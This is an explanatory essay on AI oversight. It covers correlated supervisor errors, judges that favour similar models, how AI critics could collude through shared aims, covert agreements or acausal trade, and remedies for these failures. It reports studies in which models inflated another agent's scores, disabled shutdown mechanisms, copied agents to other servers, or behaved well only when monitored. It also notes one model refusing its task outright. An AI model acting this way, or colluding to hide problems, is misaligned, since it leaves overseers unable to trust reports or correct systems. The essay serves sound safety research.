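Correlated false alarms do even more damage. In the previous section's example, people investigated a transcript whenever at least four of ten independent supervisors objected, which led them to look at 94% of the bad transcripts and 0.1% of the harmless ones. If the supervisors agree completely on half of all transcripts, those figures become 77% and 2.6%. If one transcript in 1,000 is bad, the share of investigations that find a bad transcript drops from about half to about 3%.

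### Whether errors are converging

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Counting how often two models agree would be misleading, because accurate models agree often by chance. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. An earlier measure, called error consistency, therefore subtracts chance agreement:

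*k* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For two supervisors with the same miss rate, *k* equals the correlation *r* above. Two supervisors that each miss 20% of bad cases would agree on 68% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, *k* is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5. A developer could estimate *k* this way by testing both supervisors on planted flaws.

Goel and colleagues refined this measure for multiple-choice questions. Two models that choose different wrong answers no longer count as agreeing, and the calculation uses the probability each model gives to every option. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models with extra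 training to follow instructions. A preliminary analysis suggested that using a different network design might not be enough to remove it.

This is a bad sign for oversight, because people will rely most on AI supervisors when models are too capable for people to check. But multiple-choice questions are very different from agents' transcripts, and all the models date from before February 2025. It is uncertain whether the trend has continued among the much stronger models of 2026.

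A newer paper, *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler et al., 2026), shows that models still differ in which questions they get wrong. It reports a gap between the best single model and an ideal system that always picks the best model for each question. There would be no gap if every model failed on the same questions. However, a gap can exist even when errors are strongly correlated. In the example with *r* at 0.5, someone who always knew which of the two supervisors to believe would miss 12% of cases instead of 20%. A gap measured at one point in time also can't show whether models' errors are becoming more alike.

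### When resemblance helps

These findings seem to conflict with Karnofsky's argument that a supervisor has an advantage if it resembles the model it supervises. Which consideration matters more depends on whether the supervised model knows it is doing something wrong.

A model has to notice a security hole before it can exploit it on purpose, and a copy of the model acting as its supervisor would probably notice the hole too. A copy is therefore more useful for catching deliberate deception than for catching honest mistakes. Training can also reinforce a trick that the model found by accident and didn't recognize as cheating, and a copy might not recognize it either.

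A supervisor is also less useful as a teacher when it resembles its student. In 12 pairings of a small teacher with a larger student, Goel and colleagues found that the student improved more on tasks where the two made less similar mistakes. Part of that relationship remained after they accounted for the difference in accuracy. On average, the students' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5% after learning from the teachers, above the teachers' own 79.2%.

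Students trained on correct answers reached 86.3% accuracy, the usual ceiling. But the teachers correctly answered some questions that these students still got wrong. A student that combined both kinds of knowledge would score 89.2%. The students' gain of 7.4 points over their starting accuracy closed about 66% of the gap to the usual ceiling but only 52% of the gap to the higher one.

### Judges that favor similar models

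By 2024, researchers including Panickssery and colleagues had found that language models tend to favor their own output when they act as judges. Goel and colleagues found that judges also favor other models that make similar mistakes to their own, so using a different model as the judge may not remove the bias.

Nine judges marked free-form answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, deciding whether each answer was right without seeing the correct one. The models also answered multiple-choice versions of the same questions, which showed how accurate each model really was and how closely its mistakes matched each judge's.

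One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, approved 71% of the answers from its much smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% against 41%. Across all the judges, the average correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it received was 0.84. More accurate models also tended to resemble the judges more, which explains part of this correlation. After the researchers accounted for accuracy, the correlation for individual judges was between 0.35 and 0.65.

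This bias may be a shared error rather than favouritism in the usual sense. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is marking will approve the wrong answer without favouring that model. To separate the two, researchers could give the judge the correct answer or change only the name of the model credited with the response. They would also need to try rewriting the answers in a neutral style, because a judge might prefer a familiar writing style without recognising the author.

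Whatever the cause, the bias can distort a comparison between models. Suppose two models each misbehave in 1% of transcripts, one similar to the supervisor and one unrelated to it. The supervisor catches 80% of the unrelated model's cases but only 60% of the similar model's. If it raises no false alarms, it will report rates of 0.8% and 0.6%, so the similar model will appear to misbehave a quarter less often even though the true rates are equal.

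Hall and Thompson say it is an open question whether a model auditing agents can fairly assess another model from the same company, and they have begun to study it. The AI readers in METR's investigation were credulous, but the reason is unclear. Most of the agents they read about ran on another OpenAI model, so the readers may have favored a model from their own company, or they may accept excuses from any agent.

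### What collusion would require

AI systems collude when they cooperate to keep their overseers from learning something. Karnofsky imagines an AI system that proposes a plan that would lead people to lose control of the world. Several other systems, the critics, have to look for problems with the plan. A capable critic notices the danger, but also sees that the AI systems in charge afterward could reward it for keeping quiet, for example by rebuilding it after its developers have shut it down. Less capable critics might notice neither the danger nor the possible reward.

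A critic is most likely to disrupt the plan if it sees the danger and doesn't care about the reward, either because it cares only about the near future or because it really shares its developers' aims. The first system would have to deceive such a critic or make the critic's objections hard for people to assess. Karnofsky also acknowledges that powerful systems with these properties may be hard to build.

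The simplest route to collusion is shared aims. If all the systems want AI systems in general to receive as much reward as possible, a critic advances its own aim by keeping quiet, even if nobody promises it anything. Karnofsky compares this to people dying for their country. This kind of collusion requires the systems to want the same state of the world. Two systems can cooperate if each wants the world to contain many paperclips, but they are rivals if each wants to control a large number of paperclips itself. If a system wants that control for itself and expects its developers to replace it soon, it gains little from a successor's victory, so it may prefer the reward for reporting now.

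Systems with different aims could instead make a covert agreement. They would need to communicate without people noticing or understanding, and each would need a reason to believe the other's promise. A critic would have difficulty trusting a promised reward because it would come only after the critic had helped, when the winning system no longer needed that help. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems might trust one another because they can reason about, or inspect, each other's internal states. Developers can make such agreements harder by letting some supervisors see only part of another system's output.

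The most speculative route to collusion is *acausal trade*, in which systems cooperate without communicating because each predicts how the others reason. A critic might conclude that systems like itself will all make the same choice, or that other AI systems may be simulating it to test whether it cooperates. Blocking messages would not prevent this kind of collusion. It requires systems that can predict one another well and act on such reasoning, and Karnofsky considers it an open question how likely advanced AI systems are to do so.

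Every critic that might report the danger makes silence less attractive. Let *R* be the reward for reporting, *B* the value of the later repayment, *q* the chance that the winner pays, and *s* the chance that nobody else reports. Leaving aside any punishment for silence, keeping quiet pays only if

*s* × *q* × *B* > *R*.

Suppose there are ten other critics, each with an independent 10% chance of reporting, and *q* is 20%. Then *s* is about 35%, and the repayment has to be worth more than 14 times the reward for reporting. If the ten are copies that all make the same choice, *s* is 90% and the repayment needs to be worth only about six times the reward.

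Variety among supervisors makes collusion harder, but it may not be enough on its own if the critics care about the distant future. Systems that control the world could give them a reward for colluding worth far more than 14 times an ordinary training reward.

### Models that protect other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) tested whether a supervisor would protect another model without any promise of repayment. Potter and colleagues set their experiments in a fictional AI company and gave eight leading models the job of assessing another AI agent or managing the computer files that contained it. Doing the job faithfully would lead to the other agent's shutdown, and nobody told the models to prevent this. The models learned about their past dealings with the other agent from company files or stored memories, which included a trust score out of ten.

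All eight models sometimes protected the other agent by inflating its scores, disabling the shutdown mechanism or copying the agent to another server. They did this even for agents with a record of being uncooperative, though more often for trusted ones. Some models broke the rules only when they thought nobody was monitoring them.

*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, an article in Fortune (Kahn, 2026), reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a trusted agent in 99.7% of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied the other agent in up to 97%. Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when another agent was present, compared with 1% when it was alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead refused the task openly and argued that the shutdown was unethical, which leaves the review undone but lets the developer know that it was not done.

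The setting was artificial, since real supervisors don't usually read a file that rates their friendship with the model they are checking, alongside a rule that a low score means shutdown. The models may have been role-playing. Potter and colleagues list this as one possible explanation, along with patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training, and a real motive to preserve other models. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Fortune that the researchers don't know which is right.

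Kahn also describes a Google DeepMind study that raises doubts about earlier experiments in which models schemed to save themselves. Much of that behavior came from prompts that stressed how important the model's goal was, and it almost disappeared without them. Song replied that her team's prompts contained no such language. The team also ran some of the scenarios in two software tools that companies use to build agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently copied the other model.

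*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication posted on LessWrong, retested five of the models. It confirmed that models protect other agents and usually protect trusted ones more, but its rates did not all match the original ones. The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with their own unchanged setup, possibly because Google had updated the model. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more protective, but GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less so.

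The replication's most informative test replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, there was no significant difference between how much the models protected the person and how much they protected the AI agent. This is evidence against a special loyalty among AI systems. The models may instead tend to avoid what they treat as harm to anyone they work with.

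The experiments aren't good evidence of collusion in Karnofsky's sense, since the other agent made no request and offered nothing in return. But a supervisor that inflates scores out of kindness still misleads its developer, and it may know it is breaking the rules. In 99% of the transcripts in which Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, a model that classified its reasoning judged that Kimi had noticed the conflict with its instructions and justified going ahead.

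Training may change the form of this behavior more than its overall amount. The replication tested one small model, OLMo-3-7B, after each of three training stages. The combined rate of misbehavior hardly changed, going from 16.3 to 17.5 and then 15.1 percentage points. The rate of copying the other model fell from 9.1 to 2.8 points, but the rate of behaving well only under monitoring rose from 0.7 to 5.0. A developer who measured only the copying would have thought that training had greatly reduced the problem.

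### Making supervisors differ

Karnofsky's main remedy is to vary the supervisors' abilities, incentives and access to information. Each kind of variation works against different failures.

| Change | What it mainly addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors from different developers | Shared errors and favoritism | More false alarms if one flag is enough to start an investigation |
| Different training data or random starting points | Shared errors, and possibly shared aims | Some supervisors may be less accurate |
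| Hiding who did the work and what the verdict will lead to | Favoritism and protection from shutdown | Supervisors find it harder to judge how serious a problem is |
| Different access to outputs and internal states | Covert agreements | Supervisors with less evidence make more mistakes |
| Different levels of capability | Collusion | Weaker supervisors miss more and may object to work they don't understand |
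| Rewards for confirmed reports | Favoritism and collusion | More accusations based on weak evidence |

Using supervisors from different developers reduces the number of bad cases that all of them miss, but their false alarms also overlap less, so there are more in total. For example, two supervisors might each miss 20% of bad transcripts and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones, with people investigating whenever either flags a transcript. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses 12% of bad transcripts and wrongly flags 7.4% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, the pair misses only 4% but wrongly flags 9.8%, which adds about 24,000 false alarms per million transcripts when nearly all are harmless. The improvement may be smaller than a developer expects, since Goel and colleagues found that mistakes are becoming more similar even between models from different companies.

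A developer can also create variety in its own models. Karnofsky suggests training a model several times from different random starting points and keeping versions that agree on well-understood cases but differ where the best answer is unclear. These versions might end up with different aims as well as different blind spots. The developer could also leave random facts or parts of the network out of other supervisors, which would make it harder for them to coordinate a deception. Both methods make some disagreement likely even when nothing is wrong, and people then have to resolve it.

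Hiding the work's author and the consequences of its grade from the supervisor seems to be the easiest response to the shutdown experiments. The supervisor would receive the work with no history of past cooperation and no mention of a threshold for shutdown. Unlike adding another supervisor, this doesn't automatically create more false alarms. However, a capable supervisor may recognize a related model's style, and it can guess that a safety audit has consequences.

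Rewards for reporting give a supervisor a reason to speak up against a friend or an ally. Suppose a supervisor gains *R* when people confirm its report and loses *F* when they find the report unfounded. It does better by reporting whenever its estimate of the chance that the problem is real exceeds

*F* / (*R* + *F*).

If *F* equals *R*, the supervisor should report anything it thinks more likely than not. To hear about suspicions as weak as 10%, the developer has to set *F* at one ninth of *R*. Nine out of ten reports at that level will then be unfounded, even if the supervisor judges the odds perfectly. This scheme works best for claims people can check, such as a flaw that crashes a program. When they can't check a claim, the developer may reward accusations for being persuasive.

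Karnofsky's heavy penalties for missed problems also make it risky for a colluding supervisor to stay silent about a problem that another supervisor might report. A supervisor that misses a problem by honest mistake gets the same penalty, so it will probably learn to report doubtful cases to protect itself.

### Whether a small risk of being caught is enough

Karnofsky argues that checks and balances don't have to be perfect, because even a small increase in the chance of catching deception could make it much less rewarding. Whether this is right depends on the penalty, the false-positive rate and what the model could gain from deception.

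Suppose honest work earns 1 point, successful deception earns 3, and any flag earns nothing and costs a penalty of *P*. If *c* is the chance of catching deception and *f* the chance of wrongly flagging honest work, honesty earns more on average when

*P*(*c* − *f*) > 3(1 − *c*) − (1 − *f*).

With a false-positive rate of 1%, a 5% chance of catching deception requires a penalty of about 47 points, while a 10% chance requires 19. So, as Karnofsky says, a small increase in the chance of catching deception can help a lot.

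But suppose the supervisor catches 5% of deception and wrongly flags 4% of honest work. The penalty has to be 189 points, and honest work then loses an average of 6.6 points, so the model would do better to refuse every task. If the supervisor flags honest work as often as deception, no penalty can make honesty score higher than deception. A supervisor that rarely catches deception is therefore useful only if it punishes honest work far less often. Several of the remedies above increase false alarms.

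The claim is most convincing for deception that a model has to repeat. Over 20 independent attempts, raising the detection rate from 5% to 10% per attempt raises the chance of catching at least one attempt from 64% to 88%. But a single attempt to take control would still have a 90% chance of escaping detection, down from 95%, and a model that expects its developers to replace it anyway has little to lose by trying.

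Karnofsky also wants to make it hard for a model to calculate its chance of getting caught. This should deter a model that acts only when it is almost certain of success, but a model that compares average outcomes would treat an uncertain 10% risk like a known one.

How well supervision deters deception depends on how often it catches the kind of deception the model would actually choose. A group of similar supervisors might catch 80% of bad behavior overall but none of the kind that they all overlook or agree to ignore. No penalty can deter that kind, because it is never applied. Adding one different supervisor that catches it 5% of the time could therefore deter deception more than raising the group's overall detection rate from 80% to 85%.
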